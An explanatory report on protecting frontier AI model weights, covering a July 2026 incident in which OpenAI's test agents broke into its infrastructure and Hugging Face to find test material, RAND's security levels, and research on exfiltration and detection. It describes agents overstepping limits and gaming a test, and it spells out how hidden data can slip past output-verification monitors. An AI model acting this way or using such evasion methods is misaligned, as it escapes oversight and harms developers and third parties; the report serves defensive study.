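There are fairly good reasons to think the agents took no weights. The cluster they took over supported the virtual machines where their commands ran, and a model's weights are normally on separate machines with AI chips. The largest file whose size OpenAI gives is a 731-megabyte archive that the agents brought in from outside. A trillion-parameter model compressed to 500 gigabytes would be almost 700 times larger. The agents also had no obvious use for weights, because a copy of themselves would not have helped them pass the test.

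Doubt remains mainly because OpenAI identified only a few of the 956 secrets and did not say what the rest could open. If one of them opened a store of weights, the agents had access to it for at least a few hours. A copy on that scale seems unlikely, but brief access is harder to rule out. California could have treated the incident as reportable even if the agents never reached any weights, because its reporting law has triggers that do not involve them.

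Companies keep private models on Hugging Face as well as public ones, so other developers' weights may also have been at risk. In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, and no evidence of tampering with public models. This leaves open whether anyone copied private ones. On 12 July the agents had a forged token that worked on the internal storage service for the site's large files. OpenAI reports in its timeline that they used the compromised Modal account to scan datasets, and it lists only data, code and credentials as taken from Hugging Face. The agents were looking for material about the test, so they probably had little interest in anyone's private models, though they may have been able to reach some.

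### Who investigated, and within what limits

OpenAI investigated itself with help from outside lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike, which it hired to validate the main findings. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report is almost all text, whereas the one Hugging Face published on 29 July includes code and evidence from its systems. Outsiders can therefore check little of OpenAI's account of its own network. Hugging Face hired forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

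METR and Redwood were the only investigators to publish findings independently of the two companies, but their agreement with OpenAI kept them from investigating the question of weights. The agreement covered the period from 26 June to 13 July, which ended six days before the agents read the secrets. It also excluded the extent of the security compromise. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 agent transcripts, but they could not query the company's infrastructure themselves. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not verify it.

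Within those limits they had unusually good access, including to the agents' unedited reasoning. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the passages they marked. They took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reading. METR acknowledged that the model made mistakes and might even have misled them, since the same model had taken part in the attack.

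### What the lack of public cases can show

If somebody had published the weights of a leading closed model, the public would probably know. All three older leaks came to light because somebody put the files where strangers could try them, and in Mistral's case users suspected the source before the company confirmed it. The lack of a similar case is therefore good evidence that nobody has published such weights.

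The public record is much weaker evidence about a thief who keeps the copy private. If a state stole a model for its own research, the record would look the same as it does now unless the developer noticed the theft and chose to announce it.

Developers do not always notice when their models are involved in an attack. On 17 July, four days after its agents' attack on Hugging Face had ended, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. Hugging Face's investigators had thousands of the attacker's actions to study but could not tell which model was behind them. They guessed that it was a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight model, but it was neither. They would probably have had the same trouble identifying a model run from stolen weights.

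Companies that do notice a breach may keep it quiet. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of how its technology was designed. CryptoSlate, summarising a New York Times investigation, reported that executives told staff about the breach in April but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. The public learned of the breach from the newspaper in July 2024. The hacker is not known to have taken weights, but executives could have used the same reasoning to keep a theft of weights quiet.

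OpenAI was much more open in July 2026, when it admitted its part in the attack a day after making the connection. But this is weak evidence that a company would volunteer bad news, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and its investigators had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server among the evidence.

Distillation, which takes a model's answers and not its weights, is much easier for developers to detect. In February Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges it considered suspicious to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a US House committee the same month. Anthropic could count the exchanges because they all passed through its own service, but exchanges with a stolen copy would not pass through the developer's service.

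Court records contain little about stolen model weights. The best-known American prosecution over stolen AI secrets, that of former Google engineer Linwei Ding, concerned chips and data-centre technology.

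## How well can weights be protected, and against whom?

The leading developers can probably stop most criminals from stealing their weights, but none has shown that it could stop a powerful state that made the theft a priority. People in the field usually describe security using the scale in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which runs from security level 1 (SL1), which should stop an amateur, to SL5, which might stop the most capable states. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the leading companies at or near SL3.

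### How RAND built the scale

Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six worked on information security for national security agencies, and another six were prominent figures in the security industry. The rest were four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers and two specialists in insider threats.

The researchers first sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. They then collected methods of attack, keeping a method if they could find a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely to work, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. For each method and class of attacker, the experts scored from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with only basic protection.

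RAND used these scores to place each defence in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack method it counters. For example, if only states could manage a certain attack, the defence against it would first appear at SL4. The researchers adjusted the levels after further rounds of comment, partly because some defences need a backup in case they fail. The scores are rough, since most experts commented on only a minority of the methods.

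The 38 methods fall into nine families:

| Family | Methods | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the company has not yet patched |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access controls | 4 | Using a deliberate back door in an encryption product |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a second, less secure copy of the weights |
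| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Corrupting machine-learning software that the company uses |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from a machine |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device in an office |
| Supply chain | 3 | Getting in through a supplier |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Many methods of stealing weights are cheap and ordinary. In 2024, a USB cable that gave an attacker full remote control of a device cost $180. Eight of the methods are probably feasible only for the two most capable classes of attacker, so a company that plans only for criminals may never have considered them. Strong security in one area also does little to protect another, so a company can patch all its software and still lose its weights through a forgotten copy.

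The experts broadly agreed about ordinary hacking and about weaker attackers. Their sharpest disagreements about states were over side-channel attacks, which work out secrets from by-products such as a machine's electrical emissions or timing, and over who has a large supply of zero-days, software flaws the maker does not yet know about. RAND warned that its scores might understate the threat from states. Many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

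### Five attackers and five levels

Each security level matches one class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
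| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Joint approval for sensitive access, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

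The classes describe operations, so the same intelligence agency can carry out attacks in two of them. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount the fourth kind of operation more than 100 times a year, but they reserve the fifth for a handful of targets. A company therefore has to consider both which state might attack and how badly that state wants its model.

SL2 offers no protection against insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. RAND says systems at the first four levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but it defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the operations it is meant to stop.

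### From SL3 to SL5

At SL3, a company keeps its weights in a few restricted places, on dedicated machines. Staff work with the weights through software that makes copying difficult, so a researcher can run or fine-tune a model without opening the files. The company also hires an elite outside team to attack its systems and gives that team access to its designs and code. Most of these measures resemble security practices at large banks.

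At SL4, RAND assumes that a state may have zero-days for any common program, so the company can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. It has to build its limits into specialised hardware instead, including a cap on how fast data can leave the weight store. It also needs confidential computing, in which a processor decrypts data only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read. The company bans unauthorised devices and vets its investors.

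At SL5, weights that are not serving customers are kept on a network with no outside connection. Nobody works near them unsupervised, and strict rules on moving data prevent even approved staff from taking much of it out of the room. The company makes its own hardware and software or buys them from an extremely reliable source. It also adds noise and delays to its machines so that eavesdroppers learn less from their emissions. Engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network to diagnose a failure in a critical production system, so outages may last longer.

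In 2024 RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and thought a company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. RAND had excluded anything that required new science from its list of security measures for SL5, but companies could not yet buy everything on the list.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued about details of SL3. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would keep out anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also insisted on cutting the number of people with authorised access to weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. SL4 and SL5 are therefore better treated as informed proposals than as tested standards, and RAND did not present any of its levels as a complete standard.

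### What Anthropic promises

In early versions of its safety policy, Anthropic promised stricter protection against misuse and theft for models that passed certain capability levels. It calls the current tier ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which is separate from RAND's SL3. When Anthropic introduced ASL-3 in May 2025, it said the security measures protected weights "against non-state threat actors". The policy at the time covered attacks by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees, as well as by state programmes that attack many targets indiscriminately. It excluded attacks by state programmes that specifically target Anthropic.

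That month Anthropic also excluded more insiders from the attackers ASL-3 was designed to stop. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so ASL-3 fell short of it on this point. Anthropic would presumably still treat a theft by an excluded attacker as a serious incident.

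Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. It recommends stronger security for the industry as a whole. Developers would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once their models could either replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons or automate the work of top research teams. In the second case, controls should also restrain the developer's own staff, including its chief executive.

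Anthropic does not commit to SL4 unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers pause to add safeguards and others carry on, the least careful will determine how fast AI develops. This argument applies better to pausing development than to securing weights, because good security protects a company's own model whatever its rivals do. But security also takes time and money, so a company that spends much more on it than its rivals might fall behind.

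In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. That may come before its planned security improvements are in place, since it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a broad set of them by 1 July 2027. Anthropic redacts parts of the published roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, which limits what outsiders can check.

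Anthropic also provides for some outside review. An external reviewer must examine its periodic Risk Report if the report covers models that can automate AI research and the public version omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for a review at other times. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether they worked. None of these reviews requires an outsider to try to steal the weights, though Anthropic's 2024 list of planned measures included having outside teams simulate attacks, including attacks by insiders.

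By spring 2026, Anthropic thought its defences were falling behind. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in early April, after Mythos had become capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training, and paused most new product features. It cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that held weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. Anthropic had planned in 2024 to remove standing, high-privilege access to weights, so some of this work may have been overdue.

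Anthropic also had security lapses that spring. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a badly configured website system that revealed Mythos Preview early, and the accidental publication of source code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Contractors also exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used Mythos Preview outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off the company, but nobody took weights. These incidents show that the company had trouble controlling access elsewhere, but they are weak evidence about the weight store, which presumably has stronger protection than a website or a contractor's account.

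### What other developers promise, and what they have achieved

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to additional safeguards during development for any model that has reached "Critical" capability, or that it expects to, even if it never releases the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls this an exception among developers' safety policies, but finds the details of the extra security vague or missing. The rule could also miss some dangerous models if OpenAI never tests an internal variant for Critical capability, or if a variant is riskier than the public model without clearly reaching that threshold.

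The frameworks that four other developers published in 2025 differ in which attackers they mention. Google DeepMind used RAND's scale, recommending about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Microsoft promised to protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders, and acknowledged that security for its critical tier needed more work. xAI aimed to stop motivated non-state attackers. Meta named no class of attacker, but promised to prevent theft of its most dangerous models as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Developers often revise these documents, so the current wording may differ.

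No company is known to publish its RAND level, so outsiders have to estimate. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart put most frontier developers between finishing SL2 and settling into SL3. A few of the most advanced might have started on SL4, and some were much lower. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which includes people from the AI companies, and so has better information than most. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the companies at broadly SL3, with some SL4 measures at Anthropic, such as allowing only approved programs to run. Both estimates are informed opinions, and an audit might find something different.

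SL3 may also offer less protection now than it did in 2024, when RAND's experts judged what each class of attacker could do. According to the same essay, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A criminal gang with a good AI model may now have a supply of zero-days that RAND expected only states to have, so a company could meet every SL3 requirement and still lose its weights to an attacker that SL3 was designed to stop.

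### The effort to reach SL5

The SL5 Task Force wants American developers to have the option of SL5 by about 2028, and is writing a technical roadmap and a standard. It had around 40 members when Thiergart spoke, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* mentions more than 50 participants, including data centre operators, chip providers and national security leaders.

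Thiergart expects many of the methods governments use to guard secrets to fail in AI companies. A large share of the technical staff are not US citizens, and American security clearances take too long. Splitting information into small compartments, as secret government programmes do, would slow research too much. Few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert, and there is no time to bring the whole supply chain into the United States. Thiergart instead proposes making AI systems radically simpler, which would leave attackers fewer ways in. In May 2025, it was still unclear whether a company could serve a model to users at SL5.

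RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes protecting model weights at a site divided into separate zones, with data diodes (devices that let data through in only one direction) and mathematical proofs that the links between zones behave as intended. RAND thinks builders could start now with proven technology. Because the site would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A mass-market chatbot would be hard to run this way. The design is for inference, which is running finished models. Training is harder to isolate because researchers need to intervene more often.

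In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, by which time powerful AI might already exist. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to measure the loss of productivity, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It did not give a figure for the loss, and it set physical security aside in favour of other work. The prototype is encouraging for the software side of SL5, but it provides little evidence about guards, buildings or supply chains.

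Buildings, staff vetting and supply-chain checks take the longest to put in place. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) advises companies that might ever need the top security levels to start planning them now, even if the work would take years to finish. The policy institute IAPS notes in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that security features are simpler and cheaper to include while a data centre is being built, and sometimes impossible to add later. IAPS does not think the present wave of data centres is on track to withstand attacks by advanced states. Companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on these buildings may therefore be determining how secure their weights can be in the 2030s.

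Builders do not yet have a finished standard to follow. Existing data centre standards rarely require enough protection against leaking signals, except at classified sites, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. In summer 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, published a draft on AI data centres. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the draft as an analysis of threats and gaps with basic recommendations. The agenda for a July workshop at NIST (2026) included talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on an SL5 "overlay", a set of additions to existing rules.

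The July 2026 research agenda *AI Security Priorities* gives some idea of how hard the technical work is. Experts ranked confidential computing fourth for importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Neither is among the agenda's ten most cost-effective priorities, a ranking that accounts for the effort involved and how much others are already doing. Three authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. They disclose this, and independent reviewers checked the paper with the conflict in mind. The conflict matters more for the paper's advice on testing and audits, which Irregular sells, than for its advice on hardware.

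In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, first author on RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national effort because no single company can easily pay for all this. Nevo also expects AI to make less well-funded attackers more dangerous, so SL5 defences might eventually be useful against attackers besides a few states.

### Can anyone keep out a determined state?

Brundage uses the half-joking term "security doomers" for people who think AI companies cannot keep out sophisticated states, or could do so only by slowing research too much. He disagrees with them but takes their case seriously. Defenders have to stop every attempt, because a single success is enough for the attacker. States also have enormous budgets. Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, reportedly cost about a billion dollars. RAND adds that a state can reuse the same tools against many targets,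 so each further attack costs much less than the first.

Competition makes the problem worse, because it might lead a company that knows how to protect its weights to decide not to. When Brundage wrote in early 2025, no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival. If a security measure halved the speed of research, or annoyed researchers into leaving for a competitor, no company could adopt it alone without falling behind.

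Brundage replies that companies do not need to protect everything. Ideas and code will probably leak, but weights are large, and neither customers nor most of the company's own researchers need to handle them directly. A company could therefore keep the weights in a data centre that lets through only approved kinds of questions and answers, at a limited rate, and require several people's consent to move the weights. Brundage would do this only for the most sensitive models, and wants governments to help pay for the technology. The aim is to make stealing a model cost far more than building one.

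Brass-Gershovich and colleagues provide good evidence that weights are easier to guard than ideas, but they do not show that anyone could defend weights against a top-priority state operation. They applied RAND's method to algorithmic insights and found 44 methods of attack. Their experts judged threats from people, such as spies and careless staff, to be highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. To protect ideas at the highest levels, a company might have to restrict where its researchers travel and whom they talk to. It could guard weights with fewer restrictions on daily work because they are stored in known places.

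Brundage relies on comparisons with other closely guarded assets. Nuclear powers have largely kept their weapons out of other hands while keeping them ready for use. The organisations that vouch for the identity of websites routinely protect secret keys that would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. But such a key is tiny and can stay inside one well-guarded device that staff seldom use, whereas a popular model's weights have to be in the memory of many chips, probably at several sites, while the model answers strangers' questions all day. Confidential computing might offset some of this difference, but it was not ready for full-size models when Brundage wrote, and in 2026 experts still ranked it among the most important unfinished tasks.

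The doomers' examples are also inconclusive. Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from a US government office, but many officials needed those records, and they weren't all kept in one secure place. Natanz is a better test because Iran had taken serious steps to secure it. But the attackers there had to get a small program in, whereas a weight thief has to get very large files out, which is much harder over a closely monitored network connection. An insider could still carry the files out on a drive, which is why the SL5 measures include supervised access and device inspections.

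Recent experience suggests that companies are far from having Brundage's vault. In July 2026 OpenAI's own test agents got into its store of secrets before anyone stopped them, and a capable state would have been more careful and better informed. But OpenAI had not designed that research network as a vault. The incident is strong evidence about one company's security in 2026, and weaker evidence about what a company could achieve if it tried.

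The optimists' case therefore depends on technology that nobody has yet tested at full scale against a serious attacker. Brundage's aim also becomes harder to meet as models become more expensive, because stealing one saves a state more money. Thiergart describes a more modest goal, making attacks much more expensive, which looks achievable. It would still be useful, since a state that can afford only a few such operations has to choose its targets.

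Most of this debate assumes the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. RAND warns that weights are significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have used state power to carry out cyber or physical operations at home. IAPS expects energy shortages and slow permitting to lead companies to build many data centres outside the West. Cable monitoring and guards would offer limited protection there if the host government sent in its police.

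## How would a developer know that its weights had been copied?

Reporting deadlines in frontier AI laws generally start when a developer discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has happened. A developer with poor monitoring may therefore never have to report a theft, because it may never notice one. A theft of weights is easy to miss because the originals stay in place and the service keeps running. Most ways of catching a theft in progress depend on the size of the files, which is also the thief's main difficulty.

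### The defender's arithmetic

The time an intruder needs to copy a model over a network is the file's size divided by the outgoing capacity they can use unnoticed. A connection of one gigabit per second can carry a two-terabyte file in about 4.4 hours. If only 10 gigabytes a day can leave unnoticed, the same file takes 200 days. An intruder who first shrinks it fourfold, for example by rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4, needs 50 days.

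A four-hour copy could be complete before anyone acts on an alert. In July 2026, OpenAI's responders began stopping their tests about five and a half hours after the monitoring tool raised the alarm, long enough to copy two terabytes at one gigabit per second. A 200-day copy gives the developer far more chances to notice, and the model will have lost some of its value by the time the copy is complete.

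A developer can limit the rate at which data leaves its systems. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the systems that hold its weights. Its security systems can block unusual outgoing traffic. The company expected the limits to eventually become so low that an intruder who had taken over much of its network would still struggle to get the weights out before being detected, but it had not reached that point in 2025. Anthropic also found that setting the limits forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems.

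A strict limit on outgoing data works even against smuggling methods the developer has never thought of. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. The limit has to leave room for customers' answers, but these are often text, which compresses much better than weights do. In tests on real chatbot conversations, a small language model compressed text to about 18% of its original size, and versions tuned to particular subjects reached about 10%. A developer that compressed its outgoing text this way could set a much lower limit without cutting customers off.

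The same paper tests a more extreme design. A weaker model asks a strong model questions, receives only yes-or-no answers, and then writes the reply. On problems that a stronger model could solve, ten such answers fixed 23–72% of the weaker model's mistakes on easier benchmarks and 7–38% on harder ones. But the weaker model often did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. The design might suit a few very dangerous models, but it would be a poor substitute for an ordinary commercial service.

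### How far can a thief shrink the file?

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, from January 2026, includes a simple model of how compression helps a thief. The developer inspects outgoing traffic, so an intruder who controls a server has to hide the weights inside ordinary-looking answers to fake customer accounts. The number of days this takes is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction of that size left after compression, E is the number of bits the service sends to an average user each day, N is the number of fake accounts, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the developer has a fixed chance p of noticing on any given day, the thief's chance of finishing is (1 − p)^T.

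The paper's example is a model of 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 terabytes. The thief has 200,000 accounts, can use a tenth of each answer, shrinks the file to 1/32 of its size and runs a 0.1% risk of discovery each day. Putting those figures into the formulas gives these results:

| What an average user receives each day | Full-size copy | Chance of finishing | Compressed copy | Chance of finishing |
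| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of audio | 6 days | 99% | 4.5 hours | Over 99.9% |

Allowing each user one image per day makes the theft about fifty times faster, a larger speedup than the compression gives. The paper therefore suggests separating the servers that hold a language model from those that produce images and sound, so that little besides text has to leave the language model's servers.

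The chances in the table depend heavily on the 0.1% daily risk, which is an assumption. If the risk were 1%, the thief's chance of finishing the compressed copy from a text-only service would fall from 83% to 15%. In the model, the daily risk also stays the same however much the thief sends. The model leaves out the possibility that the security team might notice the thief compressing the weights on the developer's own machines.

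The compression experiments used small models. A thief doesn't need to run the compressed file as it is, because more training after the theft can repair much of the damage from compression. The researchers cut Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 and retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. It scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, down from 56.5% before compression. The researchers call this 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. At that ratio, the 200-day copy would take about two weeks.

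A larger model, Qwen2-7B, fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.52 bits per weight. It had only 50 million tokens of repair training, so a thief who trained it for longer might do better. Shrinking a model to 1/32 of its size would leave half a bit per weight, and in the nearest test, at 0.58 bits, the smaller model's score dropped to 48.4%. The researchers also suggest that 160-fold compression might be possible for Llama-3-70B, but their only evidence is that the compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals, and they did not test that model's answers. A cautious developer might plan for a thief who can shrink the files at least tenfold, but hundredfold compression is still a conjecture.

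### Three defences inside the weights

The same researchers tried three ways of changing the weights. They fine-tuned a small model to make its weights less correlated with one another, because compression exploits those correlations. This made the model only 3–10% harder to compress, which would lengthen a 50-day theft to 55 days at most.

They also tested a defense in which the developer regularly transforms the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days no longer fit together. But a thief can convert the pieces back to a common form. After doing this, the researchers recovered one working layer with little training, although relearning a whole model at once was much harder. Adding noise to the weights hindered the conversion but lowered the model's MMLU score by 6%, and the researchers expected a skilled attacker to filter the noise out.

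Forensic watermarks looked the most promising. The researchers embedded a 128-bit code by making small changes to randomly chosen weights in one layer, which took a tenth of a second on a single GPU. The code can record a time and a place, such as a particular server. A developer that gave each server its own watermark and changed it daily could tell from a recovered copy which server it came from and roughly which day it was taken.

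The mark survived fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, and error correction recovered the whole code. The researchers did not test deliberate removal. Their own compression experiments would also be a much harsher test, because they cut the weights to about one bit each and then retrained the model on about 800 times as many tokens as the fine-tuning used. A watermark also cannot prevent a theft or alert the developer to one, so it helps only if the developer obtains the stolen files.

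### Checking answers against a trusted copy

If an attacker hides weights in ordinary answers, the developer can look for them by recomputing the answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this. It assumes that the attacker fully controls the server that runs the model, can alter any answer before it is sent, and has an accomplice among the customers.

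A language model usually picks each token partly at random, and a number called the seed fixes the outcome. The developer logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate trusted server reruns a random sample of the prompts. With the same model and seed, the server should nearly always get the same tokens. An attacker who encodes data in the choice of words has to change some of those tokens, which the rerun can detect.

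Honest servers sometimes depart from the expected tokens too. Chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, which may change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. The researchers therefore estimate how likely an honest server with the same seed and normal rounding noise would be to produce each token, which they call the fixed-seed sampling likelihood. A token that scores above a threshold is classed as safe. One that scores below it is "suspicious" if it was among the model's top few choices before the random draw, and "dangerous" if it was not.

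The check also limits how much an attacker can send unnoticed. If it would accept k different tokens at some point in an answer, the attacker can hide at most log₂(k) bits there, which is zero when only one token would pass. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that less than 0.5% of the normal capacity remained. A theft through this channel would take more than 200 times as long, so one that would otherwise take a day would take over six months.

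The paper gives two different false-alarm rates for this result. The abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, which is a hundred times lower. A service that produces and checks a billion tokens a day would get up to 10 million false alarms a day at the first rate and 100,000 at the second, both far too many for people to investigate one by one.

Checking takes fairly little compute, because the trusted server can process a finished answer in one pass instead of generating it token by token. The server can also check a random sample instead of every answer. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

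The guarantee covers only data hidden in the model's answers, not leaks through side channels such as the timing of replies or a machine's power use, nor theft through physical access, developers' laptops or stolen backups. It holds only if the logs are accurate, the trusted server is uncompromised, and the attacker can neither choose the seeds nor predict which answers the developer will check. An intruder with wide access to a company's network might be able to break some of those conditions.

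### From odd tokens to an alarm

The 2025 study left each developer to decide how many odd tokens should trigger an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest rule, raising the alarm at the first dangerous token. On each of the four models tested, the rule raised a false alarm in at least 98% of harmless runs of 250 responses. It also missed one type of attack completely.

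Their alternative adds up weak evidence across many responses. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each response by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the response contains a mismatch of a certain size and 0 if it doesn't, and q is a cautious estimate of how often honest responses contain one. The monitor sets λ, which works like the size of a bet, before it sees the response. On an honest server the score does not grow on average, so its chance of ever reaching 200, the alarm level, is at most 1 in 200. After allowing for errors in estimating q, the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. The full method averages seven such scores, each for a different size of mismatch.

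This test caught the attack that the simple rule had missed, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model. That attacker did not know the seed. An attacker who knows it can limit the hidden data to positions where two tokens are nearly tied, which looks much more like rounding noise. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor never caught such an attacker within 250 responses, even at the highest rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token.

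At 0.03 bits per token, two terabytes of weights would need more than 500 trillion tokens, so the attack is hardly practical for stealing a large model. But a 256-bit encryption key would need only about 8,500 tokens, or 17 long answers. A thief who had already copied an encrypted backup from a less closely watched system could get the key this way, so the size of the weights would no longer help the defender.

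The 1% bound also holds only if the developer measures normal behaviour while the server is clean. If an intruder is already there, the monitor could learn to treat their leaks as normal. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues add that changes in the prompts or the software may require new measurements, and commercial services change both all the time.

### Thieves who bypass the network

None of these methods would detect somebody who reads the weights directly from the hardware, for instance with a device attached to the connection between a server's processor and its GPUs. The developer may not own that hardware, since many companies rent chips in other firms' data centres. Two technologies are designed mainly to make such a theft harder rather than to detect it.

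Memory obfuscation scatters and shuffles the weights in a GPU's memory, which makes them hard to reconstruct from a raw copy of that memory. Jain and colleagues, who built such a system, describe its goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". It offers no protection if the attacker has taken over the machine that serves the model, because that machine must be able to locate the weights.

Confidential computing, one of RAND's SL4 measures, encrypts the weights on their way to the GPUs. But Jain and colleagues note that the weights are not encrypted in the GPUs' memory, so an attacker who uses physical probes to get around the access restrictions could read them there. They put the delay from confidential computing at roughly 10–20% and report that most models run without it.

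### What could prove a theft afterwards?

The best proof would be the stolen files. A checksum could identify an exact copy, and a watermark could identify an altered one. Even without a watermark, billions of closely matching weights would be very hard to explain as a coincidence. But the developer might need a court order or help from the police to get the files from a private operator, and neither is much use against a foreign intelligence service.

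If investigators can only query a suspect model, answers similar to the original's are weak evidence of theft, because they could also come from distillation. A trained response to a secret passphrase, which Banerjee suggested, would be better evidence. Someone distilling the model would be unlikely to send the passphrase by chance, so a distilled model probably wouldn't have learned the response. A thief could still remove the response with more training, perhaps without knowing it was there.

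Logs from the developer's own network could show who opened the weight files, which machine sent data out, how much it sent and where. They are most useful if the developer keeps them where an intruder cannot alter them, and for long enough to cover a theft lasting months. Encryption may hide what the traffic contained, so even a complete record can leave the developer unsure whether the weights were taken.

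Outsiders may also raise the alarm before the company does, as Hugging Face did in July. But Hugging Face noticed because it was the victim, and a theft of weights may harm only the developer until someone misuses the copy.

### What could a developer know within 72 hours?

Under a 72-hour deadline, such as New York's, a developer would probably have to report before it knew whether a copy existed. If its logs are good, it could find out within a day or so which accounts an intruder had used, whether any of them could open the weights, and how much data had left its systems. So it could often establish unauthorised access well before it could establish exfiltration.

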